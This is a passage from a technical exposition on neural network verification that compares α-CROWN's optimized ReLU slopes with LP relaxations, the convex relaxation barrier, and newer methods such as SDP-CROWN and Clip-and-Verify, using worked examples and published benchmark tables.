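| Fixed limits | only the output's pass has slopes to tune | Ld | 500 |
| Fully shared | all passes, including the output's | Ld | 500 |
| Shared within a layer | passes that bound neurons of the same layer | L²d | 2,500 |
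| Independent | none | L²d² | 200,500 |

The last two counts include 500 slopes for the output.

According to the appendix of *Beta-CROWN*, Xu and colleagues used the fully shared version, in which each unstable neuron has one slope for every backward pass that reaches it. Wang and colleagues share slopes only within a layer, and they attribute their tighter bounds and better overall performance to the additional freedom.

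All of these versions are still in use or in print. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that decodes images sent over a wireless channel. Its pseudocode for α-CROWN uses the fully shared version, with one set of slopes per layer. Each iteration recomputes every layer's bounds and then takes a gradient step on the output bound. auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, offers the other three versions. According to its *Bound Options*, neurons in the same layer have separate slopes by default, and an option to share them saves memory on very large models "at a cost of slightly looser bound". Another default holds the intermediate bounds fixed and optimizes only the last layer's bounds. A user who keeps that setting therefore cannot exceed the LP value for those intermediate bounds.

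### What sharing gives up

In the example, sharing costs nothing, because the pass that bounds T − 1 and the pass that bounds f both work best with slope ½. A different output separates them. Let ẑ = max(0, x), again with x between −1 and 3, and take

h = 4ẑ − max(0, 2ẑ − x − 1).

The second ReLU has the same input T − 1 as before, and the true minimum of h is 0. A slope of ½ still gives the tightest lower bound on T − 1. But the pass that bounds the output reaches its minimum at x = −1, where any positive slope puts the lower line below the ReLU, so the best slope for that pass is 0.

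| Choice | Limits on T − 1 | Bound on h |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, slope 1 in both passes | −2 and 2 | −4 |
| LP built on CROWN's limits | −2 and 2 | −1 |
| Shared slope ½ | −1 and 2 | −2 |
| Shared slope 0 | −4 and 2 | −4/3 |
| α′ = ½ and α = 0 | −1 and 2 | −2/3 |

Joint optimization beats the first LP with separate slopes but not with one shared slope, since the best shared slope, 0, gives only −4/3. Gradient ascent may not even find that slope. If it starts from CROWN's slope of 1 and takes small steps, it stops at ½, a local maximum. Just below ½, lowering the slope helps the output's pass directly but loosens the limit on T − 1, and the second effect is larger. The derivative is −8/3 along the direct path and 4 along the path through l, so the total is positive and gradient ascent raises the slope again.

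Sharing slopes within a layer avoids this conflict because the output keeps its own slopes, but it can still force a compromise between neurons in the same layer. Suppose one neuron has pre-activation 2ẑ − x and another has ẑ + x. With separate slopes, their lower limits are 0 and −1. A shared slope of ½ gives 0 and −3/2, while a shared slope of 0 gives −3 and −1. The gradient of a shared slope is the sum of contributions from all the limits that use it, so gradient ascent gives more weight to the limits that affect the output most. The compromise therefore loosens the output bound less than it would if every neuron counted equally.

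Giving each neuron's pass its own slopes mainly increases memory use. It adds few arithmetic operations because CROWN already treats each pass separately, but the program must store every slope, its gradient and the running averages that optimizers such as Adam keep for each variable.

### When a looser limit helps the output

An LP's value never falls when its limits get tighter, but the bound from a given set of slopes can. In the first example, with α′ = ½ and the output slope left at α = 1, limits of −1 and u on T − 1 give the upper line uT/(u + 1), so f ≥ T/(u + 1). The output's pass replaces T with x, and the bound is −1/(u + 1). This is −⅓ for u = 2 but −¼ for the looser limit u = 3. The looser limit gives a better bound because the output's pass puts T − 1 at −2, which is below l, where the derivative with respect to u changes sign. With α = ½, the looser limit has no advantage, because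 the bound is 0 for every such u.

This u has no slope to tune, but other limits do, and gradient ascent will loosen them if that raises the output bound at the current step. LeCates and Wu warn that looser limits can make more neurons unstable, each of which adds relaxation error. Luna therefore records the tightest lower and upper limits found so far and uses a recorded limit whenever the new one is looser. This is safe because every recorded limit was proven.

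Luna uses a straight-through estimator, which takes the maximum of the old and new limits when calculating the bound but ignores the maximum when calculating the gradient. With a plain maximum, the derivative with respect to the new limit would be zero whenever the old limit was larger, and the slopes that produce the new limit would stop updating. With the estimator, those slopes still receive a gradient and can recover from a step that made their limits worse.

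### The cost of recomputing the limits

With fixed intermediate bounds, each gradient step needs one backward pass from the output. Joint optimization also needs a backward pass from each hidden layer at every step. In the pseudocode of Le and colleagues, a network with L linear layers requires L(L + 1)/2 layer steps per iteration instead of L, or 21 instead of 6 when L = 6. The extra passes are also larger, since each one bounds a whole layer of neurons instead of a single output.

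A verifier can skip some of this work. The first hidden layer's bounds are already exact. Neurons that interval arithmetic has shown to be stable don't need tighter bounds either, because their relaxation depends only on whether they are active or inactive. Luna runs its backward passes only for the remaining neurons.

In branch and bound, joint optimization has to be repeated for each subproblem. Wang and colleagues' method supports this, but they found that it took too much computation for the networks they tested. Instead, they optimize the intermediate bounds once, before the first split, and afterwards update only the bounds of the neurons they split. The remaining bounds are looser than they could be, but the verifier processes many more subproblems in the same time, and this worked better for most of their networks. De Palma and colleagues had made a similar observation.

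The α,β-CROWN verifier still optimizes intermediate and final bounds jointly by gradient ascent, according to its team's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). That year the team added Clip-and-Verify, a procedure that also tightens intermediate bounds during branch and bound.

### Which linear program is beaten

Every choice of α′ fixes a set of limits and therefore an LP, whose value we can write as p*(α′). These limits come from bound propagation through the same relaxed layers, so they meet the condition of the equality theorem. If the output has its own slopes, the best α for a given α′ gives exactly p*(α′), and hence

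max over α and α′ of g(α, α′) = max over α′ of p*(α′).

A conventional LP verifier computes limits with initial slopes α′₀, for instance those from CROWN's rule, and solves the single LP built on those limits. Since α′₀ is one of the candidates on the right-hand side, the joint maximum is at least p*(α′₀), and it is larger whenever another α′ gives a better LP. In the first example, p*(1) = −½ and p*(½) = 0. Joint optimization can therefore beat the LP built on the earlier, looser limits, but no slopes can beat the LP built on the limits it ends with.

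Xu and colleagues plot this for one problem over 200 iterations. CROWN's bound starts well below the value of the LP built on the same limits, but soon exceeds that value as the slopes improve. A second LP, built on the optimized limits, has a value slightly higher than the final bound from propagation. Gradient ascent may have stopped before it reached the best output slopes. Full sharing may also have contributed, because a shared slope can leave a gap even after convergence. For h, the shared slope ½ gives a bound of −2, while the LP built on the resulting limits gives −2/3.

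Published descriptions of the result differ in how precisely they specify the LP being beaten. A poster by Xu and colleagues claims bounds tighter than "regular LP verifiers", and only the word "regular" indicates that the claim is limited to LPs with fixed intermediate bounds. Wang and colleagues specify an LP "using fixed intermediate layer bounds", but they also call tightening intermediate bounds impossible in LP. That is true of a single LP, but a verifier can solve several in sequence, using tighter intermediate bounds in each. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues built some of the LPs they compared against from jointly optimized bounds. A verifier can also solve a separate LP for every intermediate bound, and joint optimization cannot produce a tighter output bound than this procedure does.

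## The limit on what joint optimization can reach

A verifier can tighten the intermediate bounds with an LP solver instead of with slopes. It works forward from the input and solves two LPs, one for l and one for u, for every hidden neuron after the first layer, whose bounds are exact without a solver. Then it solves the final LP with those bounds. Salman and colleagues call this procedure LP-ALL. Their LP-LAST takes the intermediate bounds from a fast method with fixed slopes and solves only the final LP exactly. In the earlier network with five hidden layers of 100 unstable neurons, LP-LAST solves one LP and LP-ALL solves 801.

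No choice of slopes in joint optimization can give a bound above the value of LP-ALL. The best slopes reach that value if every bound has its own slopes.

### Tighter limits never lower the LP value

The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u, so tightening these bounds gives a hull contained in the old one and cannot lower the LP value. This also holds if the neuron becomes stable and the hull shrinks to a line segment.

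The one possible exception is when tightening a limit makes a neuron stable. The LP does not enforce l ≤ z ≤ u for stable neurons, so the tightening could remove a useful constraint, as a split did in the duplicated-neuron network. This cannot happen if the relaxed earlier layers already imply l ≤ z ≤ u, as they do for limits from bound propagation and from LP-ALL.

### The joint optimum equals LP-ALL

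Let l\* and u\* be the bounds that LP-ALL computes, and let l and u be the bounds that backward propagation computes with any choice of slopes. Let S\*ᵢ and Sᵢ be the sets of values that the two relaxations allow for the input and the first i hidden layers. We can prove by induction that S\*ᵢ lies inside Sᵢ at every layer.

- **Start.** S\*₀ and S₀ are both the input box.
- **Limits.** Suppose S\*ᵢ₋₁ lies inside Sᵢ₋₁. For a neuron in layer i, l is at most the minimum of z over Sᵢ₋₁, because no slopes can exceed the value of an LP with the same limits. That minimum is at most the minimum over the smaller set S\*ᵢ₋₁, which is l\*. Hence l ≤ l\*, and in the same way u ≥ u\*.
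- **Relaxation.** Every pair (z, ẑ) that LP-ALL allows lies in the hull of the ReLU's graph between l\* and u\*. It therefore lies in the hull between l and u, and S\*ᵢ lies inside Sᵢ.

Applying the second step to the output shows that g(α, α′) is at most the value of LP-ALL. A verifier that keeps the best bound from several iterations, as Luna does, cannot get tighter bounds than LP-ALL either, because each lower bound satisfies l ≤ l\* and each upper bound satisfies u ≥ u\*.

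To see that the ceiling can be reached, choose the slopes in the order of the layers. The first hidden layer's limits are already exact. For each neuron in the second layer, the equality theorem provides slopes that give exactly l\* and others that give exactly u\*. With these limits in place, the theorem applies to the third layer, and so on up to the output. Its condition holds at every step, since LP-ALL's limits are the exact range of z over the relaxed earlier layers. Hence

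max over α and α′ of g(α, α′) = the value of LP-ALL.

The argument needs separate slopes for every pass. With shared slopes, the maximum can be lower.

In the previous section's examples, LP-ALL gives the true minimum, 0, for f = T − max(0, T − 1), but gives −⅔ for h = 4ẑ − max(0, 2ẑ − x − 1), whose true minimum is also 0. The LP reaches −⅔ at x = −1, where the second ReLU's input and output are both 0 but the upper edge of its triangle is at ⅔. The bounds of −1 and 2 on that neuron's input are exact, so the error comes from the triangle itself and no choice of slopes can remove it.

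When a paper reports that optimized slopes give bounds "tighter than LP", the LP must therefore be LP-LAST, which takes its intermediate bounds from a method that needs less computation.

### Does α-CROWN match the barrier?

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that encloses each ReLU in a convex region determined by that neuron's own bounds l and u, whether the method works with the LP or its dual. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) state in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* that α-CROWN cannot break this barrier but "matches this theoretical limitation". They cite only the 2019 paper by Salman and colleagues for this, which predates α-CROWN and does not discuss optimized slopes.

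The proof above shows that the statement is correct for the joint maximum with independent slopes. The statement can fail for a run of α-CROWN that keeps the intermediate bounds fixed, shares slopes or stops short of the maximum.

Zhao and colleagues also correctly equate the barrier with bound tightening by repeated LPs. Every point that the relaxed earlier layers allow can be extended through the later ones, so the later layers add no constraints on the earlier neurons, and a second round of tightening changes nothing.

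Their own experiments don't test whether α-CROWN reaches LP-ALL, because their bound tightening uses mixed integer programs instead of LPs. What the experiments do measure is the value of better limits. On 85 fully connected MNIST problems from VNN-COMP, they computed the final LP with limits from several sources:

| Source of the limits | Unstable neurons, average | Final LP value, average |
|---|---|---|
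| Interval arithmetic | 634 | −25,232 |
| CROWN | 302 | −1,169 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | −578 |
| Integer programs over a few layers at a time | 102 | −24.8 |
| Integer programs from the input onward | 102 | −0.64 |

Tuning the slopes halved the distance to zero but did not increase the number of problems solved. A final integer program solved 62 problems with CROWN's bounds, 61 with α-CROWN's bounds and 80 with bounds computed over short windows of layers. The comparison omits LP-ALL, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the remaining distance slopes could have closed.

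Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *SDP-CROWN*, where the input set is an ℓ₂ ball (all inputs within a given straight-line distance of the original) instead of a box. The equality still holds, because the proof needs only a convex, closed and bounded input set. On the three networks where they could run LP-ALL, it verified 9, 10 and 24.5 percent of 200 images. α-CROWN verified 1.5, 0 and 24.5 percent, so it matched the barrier only on the third network. It took seconds per image, while LP-ALL took between 75 seconds and 36 minutes. Since both methods use the same relaxation, α-CROWN's shortfall on the other two networks must come from the search or its settings.

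### How much the barrier leaves unproven

Salman and colleagues measured the barrier in 2019. LP-ALL required so much computation that they used a cluster of 1,000 nodes and more than 22 CPU-years. They estimated that ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons would require about 100,000 LPs, which would take 11 days on one machine at ten seconds per LP. The whole study involved around 100 million jobs.

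They compared LP-ALL with three other ways of bounding a classifier's robust error, the share of test images that are misclassified or can be made so by a perturbation within ε. LP-GREEDY is the algorithm of Wong and Kolter, which uses Fast-Lin's slope everywhere. Integer programming is exact if it finishes, but they stopped it after an hour per problem. LP-ALL and these two methods certify images as robust, which gives an upper bound on the error. The third, a gradient-based attack, gives a lower bound by finding adversarial examples.

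The following results, in percent, are for MNIST networks with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons each:

| Training and ε | Attack | Integer programming | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On adversarial examples, 0.03 | 4.17 | 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 15.86 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound, 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
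| On Wong and Kolter's bound, 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

Because the joint optimum equals LP-ALL, the difference between the last two columns is the most that perfect slopes could gain over Fast-Lin's rule. In the third row, this is just under 10 percentage points. Integer programming certifies a further 27 percent of the test images. No choice of slopes can certify these images without splitting or added constraints. The solver often ran out of time, so the true error in that row is known only to lie between 16.25 and 34.37 percent.

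In the last row, by contrast, LP-ALL comes within a third of a point of the exact answer, and better slopes could remove nearly all of LP-GREEDY's excess. This network was trained to minimize a bound of the same type, so the relaxation was already fairly accurate on it. The benefit of better slopes therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues make the related point that a loose relaxation can still work well in training if it turns out to be accurate on the trained network.

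Their second experiment separates the two things that slopes can improve, the output's own pass and the intermediate bounds. For ten images per network, they searched for the largest ε that each method could certify. Some of the MNIST averages, in thousandths of the pixel range, are:

| Hidden layers and training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100, ordinary | 14.19 | 15.11 | 15.83 | 28.14 |
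| 9 × 100, ordinary | 11.35 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 31.37 |
| 9 × 500, ordinary | 12.64 | 13.27 | 16.84 | 45.84 |
| 9 × 500, on adversarial examples | 20.77 | 21.99 | 28.50 | 129.45 |

In the shallow network, solving the final LP exactly helps slightly more than improving the intermediate bounds. In the networks with nine hidden layers, better intermediate bounds account for most of the gain, as expected if looseness in early layers accumulates in later ones. This result favours joint optimization over tuning the output's slopes alone. The attack's radius is still about 2 to 4.5 times the radius LP-ALL certifies.

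These averages are rough. The search for the two LP methods stopped at a precision of 5 percent of LP-GREEDY's radius, and many of the reported gains are exactly 5 percent. For one untrained CIFAR-10 network, LP-LAST's radius is smaller than LP-GREEDY's, which is impossible if both are computed accurately.

### Using a neuron's separate inputs

To get tighter bounds than LP-ALL allows, a verifier must use information that LP-ALL does not use. For example, the triangle relaxation treats a neuron's pre-activation z as a single number, without using the fact that z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, each with its own bounds. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) derives the convex hull of a neuron as a function of all these inputs.

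For y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, the pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper edge is y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, this bound allows y = ½, although the ReLU's output is 0. Since x₂ is at most 1, y cannot exceed x₁, and by symmetry it cannot exceed x₂ either. The triangle's edge is the average of these two inequalities. If the network's output is x₁ − y, LP-ALL gives a lower bound of −½, while adding y ≤ x₁ gives the true minimum, 0.

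For general weights wᵢ, let pᵢ be the end of input i's interval that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest, and qᵢ the other end. Choose a set I of inputs and one further input h. Let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at pᵢ and all others at qᵢ. If ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but adding h to the set makes it negative, then

y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + ℓ(I)(xₕ − pₕ)/(qₕ − pₕ),

where the sum runs over I. In the example, I = {1} and h = 2 give y ≤ x₁. Together with the two lower edges and the limits on the inputs, these inequalities describe the hull exactly. Their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but an algorithm can find the one that a given point violates most in linear time.

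This makes them usable in bound propagation. The method FastC2V runs an ordinary backward pass, reconstructs the point where the bound takes its minimum, and replaces a neuron's upper line with the most violated inequality. Then it runs the pass again. Each neuron still has one lower and one upper line. The slower OptC2V adds the inequalities to an LP over three rounds. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared both with an LP solved for every neuron, which is LP-ALL, on up to 1,000 images per network. Three of their seven networks show the range of results, with average seconds per image in brackets:

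| Network | LP-ALL | FastC2V | OptC2V | Not broken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 201 (51) | 279 (9) | 429 (137) | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 307 (2,825) | 392 (57) | 528 (3,451) | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 743 (25) | 691 (16) | 771 (102) | 831 |

FastC2V verified more images than LP-ALL on every network except the large convolutional one. These results contradict a remark by Zhao and colleagues that any procedure tighter than the barrier must explicitly consider the binary variables of the ReLUs, because FastC2V and OptC2V use no binary variables.

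### Bounding several neurons together

LP-ALL also does not account for dependencies between neurons in the same layer. In the duplicated-neuron network, this loosens the bound by 0.5, and adding the single joint constraint ẑ₁ = ẑ₂ would close the gap. But computing joint constraints for all groups of neurons takes a lot of computation.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint constraints for only two or three neurons in one layer at a time. They choose the neurons with a score adapted from branch and bound, reasoning that a neuron worth splitting has a poor relaxation. Each constraint bounds a sum of terms ẑ − az, each multiplied by −1, 0 or 1, where a is the slope of one of that neuron's bounding lines. Two neurons give four such combinations and three give 20. The method bounds each combination separately for every pattern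 of active and inactive states and keeps the weakest bound, which is valid for all the patterns. It then solves LPs with the new constraints to tighten the bounds on individual neurons.

The verifier Marabou solved 301 of 344 problems with this method, against 202 with DeepPoly, which gives the same bounds as CROWN. With joint constraints for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94, because it usually ran out of time. The experiment shows that a few joint constraints can be worth the time they take to compute. It doesn't measure how far they go beyond the barrier, because Shmuel and Katz did not run LP-ALL and their final tightening also uses the condition on the network's output, a separate source of information.

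### Restricting attention to unresolved inputs

LP-ALL bounds each hidden neuron over the whole input box, but to prove f > 0, a verifier only has to rule out inputs with f ≤ 0. A backward pass often proves the property for many inputs. If the pass gives f ≥ a·x + c, the property holds wherever a·x + c is positive. The verifier can restrict the problem to the remaining inputs and recompute the intermediate bounds there. The new bounds may not hold for the excluded inputs, but the property is already proved for those.

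*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) does this in two ways. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and the pass gives f ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 1, so that only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 remain to be checked. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0, and the same applies to x₂. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to these new limits, so both coordinates now lie between −1 and 0. It needs one such calculation per coordinate. Complete clipping keeps the constraint and adds it, with a multiplier β ≥ 0, to the bound of each chosen neuron. With a single constraint, the best β can be found by sorting the values of β at which a coefficient changes sign. For a neuron with z = x₁ + x₂, the upper limit is 2 on the original box, 0 after relaxed clipping and −1 after complete clipping, so both methods show that the neuron is inactive.

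The constraints can also come from splits. If a branch is restricted to z ≥ 0 and the pass has produced the bound z ≤ a·x + c, then every input in the branch satisfies a·x + c ≥ 0. Both kinds of clipping reuse linear bounds that the verifier has already computed, so they avoid a new backward pass for each hidden layer. In a three-hidden-layer example from Zhou and colleagues, recomputing the limits on a clipped box took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while repeating the propagation took 10 seconds.

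On the control benchmark lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96 percent, from 142 million to 5.3 million. Total time fell by only 27 percent because each subproblem took longer. On the nn4sys benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but increased the total time by 80 percent, while relaxed clipping reduced both.

The same idea can work in reverse, from a set of outputs to its preimage, the inputs that produce it. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) introduced INVPROP, a method for doing this. In one test, INVPROP enclosed the states from which a simple control system reaches an obstacle within ten steps, with an approximation ratio of 1.46. An earlier LP-based method had a ratio of 4,021 and took more than twice as long, even though it also split the input region.

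### Using the shape of the input set

With an ℓ₂ ball, much of the looseness comes from giving each neuron a separate interval. Apply n ReLUs directly to n inputs and let

f = −max(0, x₁) − … − max(0, xₙ), with x₁² + … + xₙ² ≤ 1.

Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so each ReLU is bounded above by the line (xᵢ + 1)/2. Adding these lines gives f ≥ −½(x₁ + … + xₙ) − n/2. The intercept −n/2 allows every input to be at an endpoint of its interval at once, but only one input can be at an endpoint in the ball. The minimum of this bound over the ball is −(n + √n)/2, which is also the value of LP-ALL. The true minimum of f is −√n. For n = 100, the bound gives −55 and the true minimum is −10.

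SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes from bound propagation and improves the intercept. Let c be the weights on the ReLUs and g the coefficients of the linear bound. For a ball of radius ρ around zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x − ρ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂,

where the minimum acts on each entry separately, and that no larger intercept is valid for the same g. The reason is that each input contributes at least |xᵢ| times the corresponding entry of the minimum, and the most negative total over the ball is −ρ times the ℓ₂ norm of these entries. In the example every entry is −½, so the intercept rises from −n/2 to −√n/2 and the bound becomes exact.

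Ordinary bound propagation uses the ℓ₁ norm in place of the ℓ₂ norm. The ℓ₁ norm is at most √n times the ℓ₂ norm, so the intercept improves by a factor of at most √n. A later passage in the paper has "at least", which reverses the result. The proof covers one ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. For other centres, the method adds one parameter λ per layer, which gradient ascent tunes together with the slopes. The formula comes from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices. Semidefinite programming can represent dependence between neurons, but it usually takes time cubic in their number.

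On the three networks where LP-ALL verified 9, 10 and 24.5 percent of the images, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5, 81.5 and 42.5 percent. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, too large for LP-ALL, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5 percent and α-CROWN verified 2.5 percent. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all these networks so that small input changes could cause only small output changes. This helps explain why even a crude bound verified 47.5 percent on the large network and more images than LP-ALL on the other three. The crude bound multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance.

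## How close gradient ascent comes in practice

The equality theorems apply to the best slopes, which a verifier's search may not find. With fixed intermediate bounds, the LP's dual is concave in the multipliers, so every local maximum is global. Gradient ascent on the slopes has no such guarantee when the network has two or more hidden layers.

### A trap with two hidden layers

With one hidden layer, the coefficients on the post-activations are the output weights, so the lower bound on f at each input x is linear in the slopes. Its minimum over x is concave in the slopes because it is a minimum of linear functions. In a deeper network, the slopes of successive layers multiply, as in the earlier bound −α₁α₂ − α₂/2. Lyu and colleagues prove that the problem is generally non-convex for networks with two or more hidden layers.

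A small network shows what can go wrong. Let x range from −1 to 3, and take

f = max(0, max(0, x) − 1) − x/2,

with always-active neurons carrying x forward. The true minimum is −½, at x = 1. Both ReLUs have positive coefficients, so both use their lower lines. With slope α₁ for the inner one and α₂ for the outer one,

f ≥ α₂(α₁x − 1) − x/2.

If α₁α₂ is at most ½, the minimum falls at x = 3 and

g(α) = 3α₁α₂ − α₂ − 3/2.

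The best slopes are α₁ = 1 and α₂ = ½, which give the exact value −½. If the search starts at α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 0.2, the derivatives are 0.6 and −1, so a step of size 0.2 leads to α₁ = 0.12 and α₂ = 0. There, the derivative with respect to α₁ is 3α₂ = 0. The derivative with respect to α₂ is −0.64, but α₂ can't go below 0, so the search stops at −3/2, which is 1 below the optimum.

The bound is a concave function of the multipliers γ₂ = α₂ and γ₁ = α₁α₂, equal to the smaller of 3γ₁ − γ₂ − 3/2 and ½ − γ₁ − γ₂. The search has stopped at γ₁ = γ₂ = 0, with α₁ = 0.12. Raising both multipliers by t improves the bound by 2t, until they reach ½. No small change of slopes does the same, because raising both multipliers equally requires α₁ = 1.

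Whether gradient ascent reaches the best slopes here depends on where it starts. With small steps, it reaches them from CROWN's slopes, α₁ = α₂ = 1. LeCates and Wu also start Luna from CROWN's slopes, which is a sensible default but doesn't guarantee that the search finds the global maximum.

### Slopes that receive no gradient

The derivative of the bound with respect to one slope has a simple form. Let z be the neuron's pre-activation at the minimizing input, computed with the lines that the pass has chosen for the earlier layers. If that input is unique, then

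∂g/∂α = Az if A > 0, and 0 if A < 0.

When a neuron's coefficient A is negative, the bound uses the neuron's upper line, which doesn't contain α, so the gradient with respect to α is zero. This matters only if the sign of A changes later. Suppose an early neuron has the coefficient 2α₂ − 1, where α₂ is a slope in a later layer. At α₂ = 0.4 the coefficient is negative, so the early neuron's slope stays at its current value. If α₂ then rises to 0.6, that slope starts to affect the bound, and its value may be poor. The bound doesn't jump, because the coefficient passes through zero, and the slope has a gradient again once the coefficient is positive.

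Gradient ascent gets stuck in the example because a coefficient is exactly zero. CROWN's rule often produces such coefficients because it sets the initial slope to 0 for every neuron with u < |l|. If an earlier neuron affects the output only through later neurons bounded by lower lines of slope 0, the gradient with respect to its own slope is zero until one of those later slopes changes.

The signs are also why verifiers tune separate slopes for the lower and upper bounds on an output. The upper-bound pass works on −f, which flips the sign of every coefficient in the last hidden layer, so a slope in that layer can affect at most one of the two bounds. In earlier layers, a slope may affect both bounds and have a different best value for each. LeCates and Wu report that sharing one set of slopes often gives less precise bounds, so Luna optimizes the slopes for each bound in a separate run.

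Joint optimization makes the function even harder to maximize, because the upper lines then also depend on slopes. This dependence can make the bound convex in a slope even where no slopes are multiplied together, as in the earlier example with T = |x|.

### Step sizes and early stopping

Even when g is concave, gradient ascent can miss the maximum because g has kinks. For the absolute-value network, g(α) = (2α − 1) − 2|2α − 1|, which has its maximum of 0 at the kink α = ½. The derivative is 6 to the left of the kink and −2 to the right. Starting from α = 1 with step size 0.1, plain gradient ascent moves to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, then returns to 1 and repeats the cycle. Its best bound is −0.2. Shrinking the steps over time solves this problem if the search runs long enough.

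In practice, gradient ascent is run for only a small number of steps. Wang and colleagues use 20 iterations of Adam, an optimizer that rescales each variable's gradient. Their learning rate starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 2 percent per iteration, so it is still about 0.07 at the end. Xu and colleagues take 100 steps for the first bound but only 10 for each subproblem in branch and bound, and stop earlier if the bound becomes positive or stops improving.

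A verifier can use such short runs because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so it only has to clamp the slopes to this range after each step. An unfinished primal LP solve gives no lower bound on f, because a feasible point that isn't yet optimal has a value of at least p*.

The search therefore needs no proof of correctness. The bound still holds if the search uses wrong gradients, as Luna deliberately does with its straight-through estimator, or stops at a bad local maximum. A separate program can check the bound given only the slopes, including those used to compute the intermediate bounds, by running the backward passes once without any optimization. LeCates and Wu list proof production for Luna as future work.

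### Against an LP with the same limits

Measuring how well the search works requires comparing its bound with that of an LP built on the same l and u. In the plot by Xu and colleagues described earlier, the bound from that LP was slightly tighter than the optimized bound, but the plot covers only one problem.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues extend the comparison to seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with 200 images each. None of the methods in this table uses branching. The first four columns of results give the percentage of images verified, and the last two give the average seconds per image.

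| Network | CROWN | LP, CROWN's limits | Optimized slopes | LP, optimized limits | Slopes, time | LP on optimized limits, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 2.7 | 40 |
| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 5.5 | 977 |
| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 1,451 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 2.0 | 122 |
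| CIFAR, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 1.6 | 152 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 | 95 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 2.0 | 127 |

Solving the LP exactly on the optimized limits verified no additional images on any network. With the same limits, the LP bound can't be lower than the slope-based one, so equal percentages of verified images mean that both methods verified the same images, apart from numerical error.

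The MNIST network is the most informative case because tuning the slopes raised the number of verified images from 2 to 28, and the LP solver then added none. On most of the other networks, tuning changed the result for only one to three images, so there was little for the solver to add. The table shows that the search settled the same images as the solver, but not how close their bounds were, because the percentages don't reflect gaps between bounds with the same sign.

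Branching helped much more than exact LP solutions. On the MNIST network, Wang and colleagues' full verifier, which uses branching and the multipliers β, verified 70.5 percent of the images in 21 seconds on average. With β switched off and a limit of three minutes, branching still verified 66 percent. Most of what the optimized slopes left unproven on this network was therefore due to the relaxation rather than the search for slopes.

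These results are consistent with the larger gaps that Chiu and colleagues found in 2025. They compared against LP-ALL, and a search can find nearly optimal output slopes but still leave the intermediate bounds too loose to match LP-ALL.

### Small networks on one processor

Lyu and colleagues compared tuned slopes with LPs in 2019, before α-CROWN. For ReLU networks, their LP includes both lower edges of the triangle and computes the limits layer by layer with further LPs, so it is LP-ALL. They also tuned each neuron's bounds separately in this experiment. The best slopes would therefore have matched the LP, so any true shortfall comes from the search.

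The table gives the increase in certified radius over CROWN for perturbations within a box. Sensorless Drive Diagnosis is a dataset on faults in electric motors.

| ReLU network | Tuned slopes | LP | LP time divided by slope time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless, 4 layers of 20 | 11.3% | 12.4% | 2.8 |
| Sensorless, 8 layers of 20 | 13.0% | 20.7% | 2.3 |
| Sensorless, 12 layers of 20 | 25.1% | 37.3% | 2.2 |
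| MNIST, 5 layers of 20 | 6.5% | 9.9% | 9.5 |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 | 30.8% | 33.8% | 4.6 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 5.9% | 6.6% | 42.8 |

Gradient-based tuning achieved between 63 and 91 percent of the LP's gain. The figures contain some noise. For ℓ₂ perturbations on the smallest MNIST network, tuned slopes gained 6.8 percent and the LP gained 4.5 percent, which is impossible if both figures are accurate. Differences of two or three percentage points may therefore mean little, but the gaps on the two deeper Sensorless networks are larger.

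Both methods ran on the same type of processor without a GPU, so these time ratios reflect the algorithms better than most published ones do. The LP's relative running time grew quickly with network width. On a seven-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, tuning took 45 seconds per image, while the LP had no result after 10,000 seconds.

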